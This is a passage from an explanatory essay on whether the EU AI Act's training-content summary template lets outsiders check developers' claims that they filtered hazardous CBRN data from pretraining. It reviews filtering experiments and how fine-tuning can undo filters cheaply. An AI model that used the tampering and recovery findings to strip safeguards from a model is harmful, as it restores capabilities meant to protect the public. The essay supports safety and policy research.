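# The EU public summary of AI training content and what it shows about the filtering of hazardous data

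## The duty to publish a training summary, and why people look to it for filtering

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training content. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks, and its provider is the company or body that places it on the EU market. Providers fill in a standard template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary describes in broad terms what the model learned from, such as large public datasets, websites that the provider's software collected, user data, and text that other AI models produced.

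Some developers also say that before training they removed hazardous data, meaning material that could help someone cause mass harm. Most often they mean text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A member of the public cannot confirm such a claim from the EU summary alone. A provider may describe a safety filter there, but it doesn't have to if the filtered material is legal to publish, and readers cannot compare the description with the data. The summary still has uses, but understanding them requires some knowledge of how models learn and what the EU wanted from the document.

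### How a model learns, and what a filter takes away

A large language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that encode nothing useful at first. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make it slightly better at predicting what comes next. Developers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the highest size band in the template begins at 10 trillion tokens. Most of what a model knows about history, chemistry or programming comes from this stage. Post-training follows, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers written by people, ratings of which of two answers is better, and exercises that a computer can mark. This stage turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, and it is also where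 developers usually teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

To filter hazardous data, a developer decides what counts as hazardous, screens the documents it has collected and discards those that meet the definition before training the model. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so software does the screening. The developer might first flag suspect documents by the words in them, which takes little compute, and then use a classifier, a model that scores a document for some property, to choose which of those to drop. Any such filter will discard some harmless biology and miss some of the hazardous kind, and making it stricter reduces the misses but discards more harmless text.

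Developers cite filtering as a safety measure because the usual alternative, training a model to refuse, leaves the hazardous knowledge inside it. A user who finds the right phrasing may get that knowledge out, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. On the face of it, a model never trained on the material has no such knowledge to extract. The argument matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can neither monitor how people use them nor take them back.

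Experiments support this. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications, from the pre-training data of language models. The filtered models kept their general abilities but scored low on tests of "proxy" knowledge, which stands in for the dangerous knowledge itself. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore the missing capability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which filtering resisted tampering better than other safeguards and took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute to undo. One of the studies it cites, by Rathi and Radford, found that filtering reduced performance in the removed domain more as models grew. That is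 encouraging for large models, although the largest in the study had 1.8 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than leading commercial models.

The same paper describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for biological models and gives unusually specific examples. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Both are specialised tools, so the EU duty may not apply to them. Evo 2 also shows that a precise account of what was removed does not establish how well the filtering worked. Other researchers improved some of its dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded viral genomes, and nobody knows how well it would have performed if its developers had not filtered the data.

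Filtering is therefore a reasonable basis for thinking that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but this is an inference from data to behaviour, and it can fail in several ways. The filter can miss documents, and later training can reintroduce the subject. A capable model may also infer some of the missing material from the ordinary science in its training data. A model connected to a search engine can look things up while answering, which the summary largely doesn't cover, because the European Commission does not require providers to report material that a model only retrieves in operation, unless the model learns from it.

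### What the law asks for

Publishing a training summary is one of four duties that the AI Act places on all providers of general-purpose models. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them, and for national authorities. They must give information to companies that build products on the model, and they must have a copyright policy. Article 53(1)(d) also requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) points out that providers will meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents. People probably bring safety questions to the summary more because it is one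 of the few things outsiders can see than because of its design.

Recital 107 gives the best guide to how much detail the summary needs, although recitals only explain the aims of an EU law and are not binding by themselves. It describes a document "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account for trade secrets, and suggests listing the main data collections and explaining the other sources in narrative form. The stated purpose is to help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. A summary is therefore detailed enough if someone can use it to pursue a right. People worried about weapons knowledge usually have no such right, unlike a novelist whose books may be in the data.

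The wording also limits what providers must disclose about filtering. The duty covers every kind of data *used* for training, at every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not the law protects it. Documents that a filter removed were not used for training, so a provider can account fully for its training content without mentioning them.

Every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of free and open-source models, must publish a summary, according to the European Commission's published Q&A. Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers only from supplying the technical documentation and the information for companies building on the model. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. For many openly released models, the summary is therefore the main account of training data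 that the Act requires. Filtering claims also matter most for these models, because few of the developer's other safeguards remain effective after the model is downloaded.

### The purposes the Commission had in mind

In the Explanatory Notice that accompanies the template, the European Commission lists who the summary should help. It starts with holders of copyright and other intellectual property, who need to know what went into a model before they can enforce their rights. The summary may also help people whose personal data a provider collected, and consumers more generally. Companies that build on a model can judge how diverse its data is and take steps against discrimination or a narrow range of languages. Researchers can use the summary for scientific study, a benefit the Commission places under freedom of information and freedom of science. The Commission also expects some benefit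 to competition, for example when customers learn that a provider trained its model on another model's output or on data from its own users.

The list does not include checking safety filters. The Commission comes closest in its passage on research, where it hopes that academic institutions will evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". A biosecurity researcher could fairly claim to be an intended reader. If a summary should support research into harms from data, then a provider that filtered out hazardous data arguably has something relevant to report.

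This argument is limited, though, because a purpose stated in an explanatory text gives the researcher grounds for asking but does not oblige the provider to answer. The Commission also explains that it asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and that it meant to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Filtering is part of that curation. The template does cover how providers avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, but much hazardous data, including published science, is legal.

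The European Commission presents the template as a "common minimal baseline", and providers are free to disclose more than it requires. A detailed account of a filter in a summary would be welcome evidence, but the template does not require one.

### When the duty applies

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | The Commission issues the template and the Explanatory Notice |
| 2 August 2025 | The duty begins to apply |
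| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains the power to enforce it |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

The deadline for a summary depends on when the model reached the EU market. If that was on or after 2 August 2025, the summary was due by the day it reached that market. If the provider later trains the model on more data and this changes the summary, it must publish an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For a model that reached the market before 2 August 2025, the provider has until August 2027 to publish a summary. Even then, it may leave gaps where the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as it states and justifies them.

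No one could enforce the duty during its first year. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries after what they call an exhaustive search. Enforcement began in August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and the AI Office can now request information and impose fines. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

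The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 but did not delay the duty to publish a training summary. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the text of Article 53. It changed parts of the two articles that hold the Act's timetable, but left unchanged the provision that started the duty in August 2025 and the one that gives older models until August 2027. WSGR Data Advisor, a bulletin from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, likewise concluded that the amendments did not affect the start of enforcement. A deadline of 2 December 2026 in the new law concerns the marking of AI-generated content, not training summaries.

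The amendments mention cleaning training data once, in a recital that lists it among the measures that could help stop AI systems from producing sexual images of children, or intimate images of people who have not consented. EU lawmakers evidently accept that removing data can work as a safeguard, but they did not apply this idea to weapons or add anything about data cleaning to the summary.

### Disclosed, applied, effective

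A claim that a provider "filtered out" hazardous data combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the provider disclosed a filter, whether it applied that filter to the data for this particular model, and whether the filter worked.

Anyone can check whether a provider has disclosed a filter by reading its summary and other public documents. A description is useful because others can hold the provider to it. The absence of a description is much harder to interpret, because it is equally consistent with no filtering and with very careful filtering that the provider would rather not explain.

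The public mostly has to take the provider's word that it applied the filter. A company might build a filter for one model and skip it for the next, or run it on pre-training data but forget the material it bought later for post-training. A provider's statement in the summary is some evidence, since the European Commission expects providers to report accurately and in good faith, and the AI Office can act against those that do not. But only the provider has the best evidence, such as records of what the filter removed and from which datasets, unless it publishes them.

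Only tests of the model can show whether the filter worked. *Deep Ignorance* measured the hazardous knowledge left in its filtered models, then tried to train the removed knowledge back in. Ideally, such tests also compare the filtered model with an unfiltered version, which Evo 2 lacks. Even if a provider publishes an honest and complete summary and runs its filter exactly as described, the model might still contain too much hazardous knowledge because the definition of "hazardous" was too narrow.

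## What a filtering claim must state before anyone can check it

In August 2025 two groups published filtering experiments in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. *Deep Ignorance* came from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The two teams made different choices at almost every step, and the differences show which facts a reader needs to know what "we filtered hazardous data" means.

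### A filter published step by step

*Deep Ignorance* took its definition of hazardous text from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Experts wrote the test's questions to cover biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons maker would need. The test's creators also collected about 24,000 related scientific papers. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to extract technical terms from most of these papers, and the list had 6,178 terms after a second round of checks.

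The filter compared every training document with the list and kept any that contained fewer than two of the terms. The simpler version discarded all the others. In the two-stage version, a classifier scored these flagged documents and put those that looked harmless back into the training data. The classifier processed less than a tenth of the documents, so even the two-stage filter added under 1% to the computation needed for training.

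The word list alone removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. The researchers also filtered the data for annealing, a later stage in which the model trains on a smaller mix with more science and examples of instructions. From that mix, the word list removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens each. Training from scratch is the expensive part of such an experiment, but it lets them attribute a difference in scores to the filter.

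WMDP-Bio offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the model trained with the word-list filter scored 35.4%. The researchers also ran a harder version, in which they never showed the model the options side by side and instead checked which answer it rated as most likely. On this version, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered model scored 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The two models' averages over four tests of ordinary knowledge and reasoning barely differed, at 56.05% for the unfiltered model and 55.53% for the filtered one.

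The filtered models withstood further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the researchers' comparison safeguards could take. The researchers concede that this isn't a large amount in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the harder thing to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

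Filtering gave no protection against information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had a model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that uses extra training to scramble how a model processes harmful topics, did prevent the model from using the abstract this way. But none of the models withstood further training combined with the abstracts. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be considerably more capable than its test scores suggest.

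### Anthropic's experiment and the 33% figure

Chen and colleagues targeted material on all CBRN weapons, not only biological ones. They compared six ways to recognise hazardous documents, ranging from a list of names to a large language model that applied written rules. The large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of hazardous documents that a classifier catches with the share of the documents it flags that are hazardous, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. The team used the smaller model to scan the whole pre-training corpus because the large one would have cost too much.

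These F1 scores come from artificial documents. The team had no labelled real documents, so it had language models write hazardous and harmless ones. The ranking did not hold on real data. When the team added the large model as a second check on the small one, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

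They settled on the small classifier alone and removed every document that scored above 0.939. The filter, they report, cut performance on hazardous questions by 33% "relative" to a random baseline. The questions came from WMDP, so chance is again 25%, and the arithmetic is:

- Without the filter: 33.7% − 25% = 8.7 points above chance.
- With the filter: 30.8% − 25% = 5.8 points above chance.
- Share removed: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 0.33, or one third.

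The calculation is correct, and subtracting chance is sensible because a model that knows nothing would still score 25%. But the filter lowered the raw score by only 2.9 points and left two thirds of the above-chance score in place. Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points, so at the extremes of both margins, the share removed could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The unfiltered model scored only a little above chance, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. The team found no significant drop at this threshold in its tests of harmless abilities.

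The word-list filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the model's above-chance score on the 868 multiple-choice questions and all of it on the harder version. Only the form of the test changed, so a percentage on its own is weak evidence, even when it is accurate.

### What later experiments add

Unlike these two experiments, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. When they removed whole documents, their largest model was only as good at medicine as a model trained on unfiltered data with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed only the medical words and phrases, that fraction fell to less than a seven-thousandth.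 Both effects grew with model size, from 61 million parameters upwards.

The trend also holds for subjects closer to the real concern, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found it in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which any text can teach, while larger models learn more of the specifics that only the removed documents contain.

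No one knows whether this continues in the largest commercial models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at each of their two largest sizes, and they don't know how post-training would affect the result. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter correctly approved. Among experiments with a reported model size, *Deep Ignorance* still has the largest, at 6.9 billion parameters.

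Later evidence on durability is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers retrained filtered models on the removed data and restored nearly all of the lost performance for under $80, even for a model with 3 billion parameters. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. This supports the view that the real obstacle to reversing a filter is access to the data, which is public for many protein models.

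Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found even less resistance. They filtered medical documents out of the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model, and then training it on about 100,000 tokens of medical text was enough to bring it level with an unfiltered one, compared with 300 million tokens in the earlier experiment. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, which may improve quickly once it picks up the vocabulary and style, while the earlier team asked questions about biology. Glarou and Jaggi also raised the resistance about twentyfold by regularly training the model, during pre-training, to predict some of the removed documents less well.

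### Seven facts that make a claim checkable

Several leading developers had mentioned filtering by the time *Deep Ignorance* appeared. *Deep Ignorance* criticizes the fact that none of them gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result. A reader needs those details to check a filtering claim. The paper's experiments suggest that the reader also needs to know which stages of training the filter covered, how often it made mistakes and what it deliberately left alone.

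| Fact | *Deep Ignorance* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard definition | Biology close to the subjects of a public test | Written rules on CBRN weapons |
| Training stages covered | Pre-training and annealing | Pre-training |
| Method and threshold | Word list, in one version followed by a classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | Fine-tuned classifier with a threshold of 0.939 |
| Error rates | Measured for the word list on labelled documents, not on the real corpus | F1 of 0.94 on artificial documents |
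| Amount removed | 8.42% of pre-training documents; 4.96% or 9.36% of annealing documents | Not stated |
| Exceptions | None stated; every document went through the word list | None stated; the classifier scanned the whole corpus |
| Tests of the resulting model | Hazardous and ordinary knowledge, further training, information in the prompt | Hazardous and ordinary knowledge |

Without a hazard definition, a reader may assume that a filter covers weapons when it doesn't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety filtering of pre-training data for duplicate text, personal data and "not safe for work" content, but leaves the detection of individual harms to future work. A filter aimed at weapons can also be too narrow. In the protein experiment, a model with 650 million parameters mostly lost ability on the virus families that the researchers had removed, and its performance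 on other families hardly changed. A filter for a short list of threats might likewise leave a model well informed about threats just outside the list.

A developer also has to say which training stages the filter covered, because each stage brings in new data. In *Deep Ignorance*, academic papers made up over a fifth of the annealing mix and most of the documents that the filters removed from it. If the researchers had filtered only the pre-training data, the model would have trained on the papers that the filters caught. They even ran the word list over exam questions used in a small side experiment. Commercial developers add much more data after pre-training, including synthetic data, which is text written by other AI models. If those models were trained on unfiltered data, their text can reintroduce what the filter removed, even though the statement "we filtered our pre-training data"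 would still be true.

The method matters because different kinds of filter fail in different ways. A word list misses hazardous text that uses ordinary language and flags harmless text that uses technical terms. One of the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament, apparently because the pandemic had cancelled the tournament. The threshold can matter as much as the method. In the same paper, raising the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 reduced the share of annealing documents that the two-stage filter removed from 4.96% to 2.02%. Two developers could therefore truthfully name the same classifier and have very different filters. Readers also cannot compare thresholds across classifiers, because a score of 0.9 may mean something quite different for each one.

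A developer should report both misses and false alarms, because these error rates show how well a threshold works in practice. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. At that catch rate, a filter would still miss 20,000 of every million hazardous documents. The share of flagged documents that are false alarms is probably higher on real web text, because relevant documents are rare there but made up over a third of the test set.

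Small changes in these rates can have large effects. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to an accurate filter, even a slight increase made it much less effective, although filtering more aggressively made up for some of the loss. Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, so the filter treated any hazardous text in that half as harmless. The resulting model was about as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. It also matters which documents the error rates were measured on, as Anthropic's artificial documents showed. A developer could draw a random sample of the real corpus, have experts label it and report the filter's error rates on that sample.

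The amount of data removed is the easiest fact to publish, and it roughly indicates the scale of the filtering. A filter that removes one document in twelve, rather than one in ten thousand, probably also removes some legitimate science. The figure needs a unit, since 5% of documents may be far more or less than 5% of tokens, and each filtering stage needs its own figure. Removing more data doesn't make a model proportionally safer, though. For the 650-million-parameter protein model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

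Neither team had exceptions to declare, because both filtered all their data. A company has more reasons to make exceptions. It might leave medical textbooks unfiltered because customers want a model that is good at medicine, or skip a licensed dataset that it trusts. It might also apply a classifier built for English to other languages without checking that it works. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained only on English text. An exception can also cover a whole model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. If the company said only that it filters its data, a reader wouldn't know which version they had.

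Finally, the claim has to include test results for the trained model. The developer should name each test, give the score expected from guessing, and compare the model with an unfiltered one. If training an unfiltered version of a very large model is too expensive, a comparison between smaller filtered and unfiltered models would be reasonable evidence. If the developer says that the filter resists tampering, it should state how much further training it tried, on what data, and what counted as recovery of the filtered knowledge. If the model can search the web, the developer should also test it with hazardous information in the prompt, because filtering is known to fail in that case.

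Some details, such as the exact words on a list, could help people get around the filter, so developers may object to publishing all this. But *Deep Ignorance* released its code, models and removal rates while withholding the removed documents and redacting the sensitive parts of its prompts. A developer could likewise give all seven facts without naming any hazardous document. If an exact threshold seemed too revealing, the developer could instead publish the error rates at that threshold, which would be more informative anyway.

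## What the template asks about filtering

The template has no field for hazardous-data filtering, and a provider can complete every mandatory part without giving any of the seven facts needed to check a filtering claim. The two most relevant fields are near the end. Providers must fill in the one on illegal content but may leave the one on other data processing empty. Nearly all the other fields describe the data that remained after any filtering, which still helps show what kinds of data a filter would have had to handle.

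Blankvoort and colleagues note that the blank form is only six pages long. Its three sections cover the model in general, the sources of its data and the processing of that data. Most parts end with a box for voluntary comments, so a provider has plenty of room to describe a filter if it wants to.

### Size, content and languages

Section 1 opens with the provider's name and contact details, the exact model versions the summary covers and the date they reached the EU market. If the model is a modified version of another general-purpose model, the provider must name the original and link to its summary where one exists. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model reports only the data it added, so readers have to consult the original model's summary to learn about the pre-training data.

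Providers then give the size of the training data by ticking a band:

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

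The European Commission asks for the size of the training data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model", and elsewhere the form gives filtering as an example of pre-processing. Providers therefore report how much data remained after filtering but not how much they started with, so a reader cannot work out how much they removed. The size bands are also very wide. The middle band for text covers a ten-thousandfold range, so a filter that removes a twelfth of the documents, as the word list in *Deep Ignorance* did, would rarely move a model into a different band. Each figure combines all the data sources, and providers may leave out datasets that keep changing.

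Beside each size, providers describe the types of content in general terms. The Commission's examples for text include fiction, scientific text, press publications and source code. An entry for "scientific text" shows that some science remained in the data, but this is true of almost any large model, so readers can learn little about filtering from it. A provider could add that it left out certain areas of biology, but the instructions don't call for this.

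The entry on languages lets a reader ask whether the filter worked in every language the model trained on, since a classifier trained only on English may not work in others. Providers also give the month in which they last collected data and say whether the model continues to train on new data after that. If it does, a filter run only once, before the original training, will not have covered the newer material.

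### Where the data came from

Section 2 lists the data sources and starts with a rule that largely hides filtering. The European Commission defines a dataset as a "single, pre-packaged collection of data" and tells providers not to report a filtered version of it as a new dataset. Suppose two companies download the same public archive of web pages. One trains on all of it, and the other first removes every document that a classifier flags as hazardous. Both enter the same name and link. The rule makes sense for copyright holders, who need to recognise the collection that may contain their work. But it also means that listing a famous dataset in a summary is no evidence that the provider trained on all of it.

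#### Public datasets

Providers must name and link to each "large" public dataset. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text or images, that the provider used for training. The Commission measures this after filtering too, and tells providers not to split a dataset to get below 3%. A filter that removed most of a dataset could still push it below 3%, and the provider would no longer have to name it.

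A provider that trains a model on 1 trillion tokens of public text can leave a dataset of up to 30 billion tokens unnamed. A specialised scientific collection could easily be smaller than that. The 24,000 papers behind the test in *Deep Ignorance* would total about 240 million tokens if each had 10,000. Providers describe such datasets together in general terms, for example by language and by whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, but the suggested description doesn't include their subject.

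The names are still useful because many public datasets have their own documentation, where their compilers may explain what they removed. A reader can follow the link and find out whether anyone filtered the dataset before the provider downloaded it.

One instruction in this part might require a provider to mention its own filter. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". Read literally, this covers a provider that took everything except the hazardous documents, although that provider could comply by writing that it removed low-quality and unsafe text. The Commission probably had simpler choices in mind, such as taking only the pages in certain languages, because it treats filtering separately in the rule about new datasets. But the instruction applies whether or not the removed text was legal, so it is the best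 argument in the mandatory part of the form for disclosing a hazard filter.

#### Private and licensed datasets

For data licensed from rights holders, providers only confirm that they have such agreements and tick the types of data involved. A company that licensed the full archive of a scientific publisher would tick "text" and not have to name the publisher or the subjects. Providers must name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known, and otherwise give a general description. This is a serious gap for anyone checking a filter, because specialised technical material is the kind of data a company might buy.

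#### Crawled websites

If a provider collected web pages itself, it must name its crawlers, the programs that fetch the pages. It must also explain their purpose and behaviour, state when they ran and describe the kinds of sites they visited. A provider that kept its crawlers away from certain sites for safety reasons could say so under behaviour, although the Commission's examples concern paywalls, passwords and the instructions that website owners publish for crawlers.

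The provider then lists the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content it scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list includes only domains whose content went into training, so a site that a filter removed entirely should not appear. A site may also be missing because too little was scraped from it. The ranking is based on the amount scraped, but the size bands and the 3% limit are based on the amount left after pre-processing, so a site could rank high even if a filter had discarded most of its pages.

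As soon as the form appeared, critics also found its 10% rule unclear. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex, describes uncertainty about whether the 10% applies to each type of data or to all of it together, and about how to measure size. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), by the digital-policy group Open Future, gives the example of a model trained mostly on text, with some images and video. If all sites were ranked together, those full of text could crowd out the specialised sites that supplied the images and video. For a hazard filter, this matters most where the dangerous information is in diagrams or demonstrations instead of prose.

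The list also leaves out web pages that someone else collected. A provider that relied on Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, reports it as a public dataset and does not have to list the domains. For sites below the cut-off, the Commission recommends that providers answer questions from people with a legitimate interest, such as rights holders. The recommendation is voluntary and concerns copyrighted works and other protected material, so a biosecurity researcher would have a weak claim to a reply.

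#### User data, synthetic data and other sources

Providers answer yes or no on whether they trained on people's conversations with the model and whether they trained on data from their other products. If they used data from other products, they describe those products in general terms. Conversations can contain hazardous questions and, if the model's refusals failed, hazardous answers. A provider that trained on conversations should therefore filter them, but the form doesn't require it to say whether it did.

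For synthetic data, providers must name any general-purpose model on the market whose output they trained on and link to its summary. They must also give some information about other models they used for this, including their own unreleased ones. This helps readers trace synthetic data to the model that produced it. If a company says it filtered its pre-training data but also trained on text from an older, unfiltered model, readers can then look into the older model.

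The same part exempts providers from reporting AI models that they used to "clean or enrich" data. The Commission's examples concern enrichment, such as writing descriptions for images, but a classifier that removes hazardous documents is plainly a cleaning tool. It produces no training text, so it doesn't belong under synthetic data, and no other entry requires the provider to name it.

The final entry covers all other sources, including digitised books, examples labelled by people and human feedback. Example answers that teach a model to refuse weapons questions would often belong here. A provider might describe them in some detail, and a hurried reader could mistake that description for an account of filtering, although refusal training adds examples to the data rather than removing any.

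### The illegal content field

The first part of Section 3, which deals with data processing, covers copyright. Providers state whether they signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and explain how they respected rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Honoring these opt-outs can remove hazardous data by accident. If a scientific publisher opts out and the provider complies, the publisher's virology papers are excluded along with the rest of its papers. The model would then be trained on less virology even though the provider had no safety filter.

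The second part, 3.2, is headed "Removal of illegal content" and has one box for a "general description of measures taken". The instructions give "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" as examples. Developers also use these tools to filter hazardous data. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used a two-stage filter that combined keywords with a model-based classifier. An entry here may therefore look like a description of a hazard filter when it only describes the removal of illegal content.

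The main restriction is that the content must be illegal under EU law. The European Commission says it wants to reduce the risk of a model reproducing illegal content and spreading it at scale. This concern about copying fits terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse well. People filter weapons-related science for a different reason, because a model that has learned from a paper can help someone make a weapon without repeating any of the paper's sentences. The paper itself may also be legal.

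The field also requires little detail. Providers need not disclose "specific details about the provider's internal business practices or trade secrets". Open Future predicted that a company could comply by writing "We implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms", and the instructions don't clearly rule that out. In *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the law firm WilmerHale reads the field as calling for a "narrative description" of content moderation. That suggests more than one sentence, but a narrative can omit the threshold, the error rates and the amount removed. The copyright part requires more detail, including the opt-out protocols that providers honoured.

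The instructions call removal measures "advisable" where the training data is likely to include illegal content, so the template itself doesn't require filtering. Providers must describe what they did, and one that did nothing could presumably say so. Other EU laws may still make it unlawful to collect or keep such material, and the Commission leaves providers responsible for complying with them.

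#### Is a hazard filter "data selection"?

The last sentence of the instructions excludes "data selection practices" from these measures and gives the example of selection meant to make a model more capable. A provider that prefers not to discuss its hazard filter could rely on this exclusion. Filtering is a way of selecting data, and the exclusion isn't limited to selection that improves a model, because the Commission gives that only as an example.

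The example still suggests that the exclusion for data selection doesn't cover hazard filters. Developers routinely choose textbooks over spam, or add more computer code, because they want a better model, and these choices are commercially sensitive. A hazard filter has the opposite aim, since it removes knowledge that would make the model more capable in one area. It looks much more like removing illegal content, and it uses the same tools. If every filter counted as data selection, the exclusion would also cover the keyword lists and classifiers that the instructions give as examples of measures to report. The exclusion therefore can't depend on the technique. It most likely depends on the purpose, in which case it doesn't cover a filter against weapons instructions.

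Even if a hazard filter doesn't count as data selection, the provider must describe it in 3.2 only if it targets *illegal* content. Most hazard filters mainly remove legal text, so the exclusion of data selection matters only where hazardous and illegal material overlap.

If a provider takes the other side and argues in 3.2 that a hazard filter is a way of selecting data, the instruction about large public datasets in 2.1 applies more clearly. That instruction requires the provider to indicate its approach to selecting parts of those datasets, so the provider can hardly deny there that the filter selected anything.

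### The optional field

The final part, 3.3, is the natural place to describe a hazard filter. Its heading includes the word "optional", and it covers measures taken "before or after the training of the model", so it includes both filtering and later safeguards. A provider could put all seven facts here, or summarise them and link to a technical report.

However, the European Commission limits its encouragement to information that matters for "the respect and exercise of rights protected under Union law". Information about filtering out personal data easily meets this condition, because people have rights over their data. Filtering out weapons-related biology protects the public in general, so information about it fits less well, although a researcher could still appeal to freedom of science.

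This framing lets a reluctant provider justify leaving the box empty, but providers can still choose to fill it in. The Commission even suggests that they use the optional parts to describe material that a model retrieves while answering, because it can strongly influence the output. Such descriptions would also help in assessing claims about filtering.

An empty optional field is very weak evidence about whether a provider filtered its data. A completed one is worth reading closely, because the provider volunteered the description in a document that the AI Office can check for accuracy.

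### From "unwanted" to "illegal"

An earlier outline of the form would have covered hazard filters more directly. The European AI Office (2025) presented this first outline to a working group on transparency and copyright on 17 January 2025. It had "Removal of unwanted content" where the final form has "Removal of illegal content". Providers were to describe the content they deemed unwanted in their training data and list the measures they took to avoid or remove it.

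A company that removed dual-use biology would have found it difficult to leave that out, even if the material was legal, because it had evidently decided that it didn't want the material. The two entries correspond to two of the seven facts, the hazard definition and the method. The outline did not ask for the other five, so readers could not have used it to check a filtering claim, but they would have learned which companies filtered for weapons knowledge and roughly what those companies meant by it.

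The wording of the two versions is close enough to show that one grew out of the other. The examples of blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers are identical. Around them, "list the measures" became a "general description", and the Commission added the sentences on trade secrets and data selection. It also dropped a note saying that providers could mention filtering by the people who had compiled a dataset. Other parts of the form changed too:

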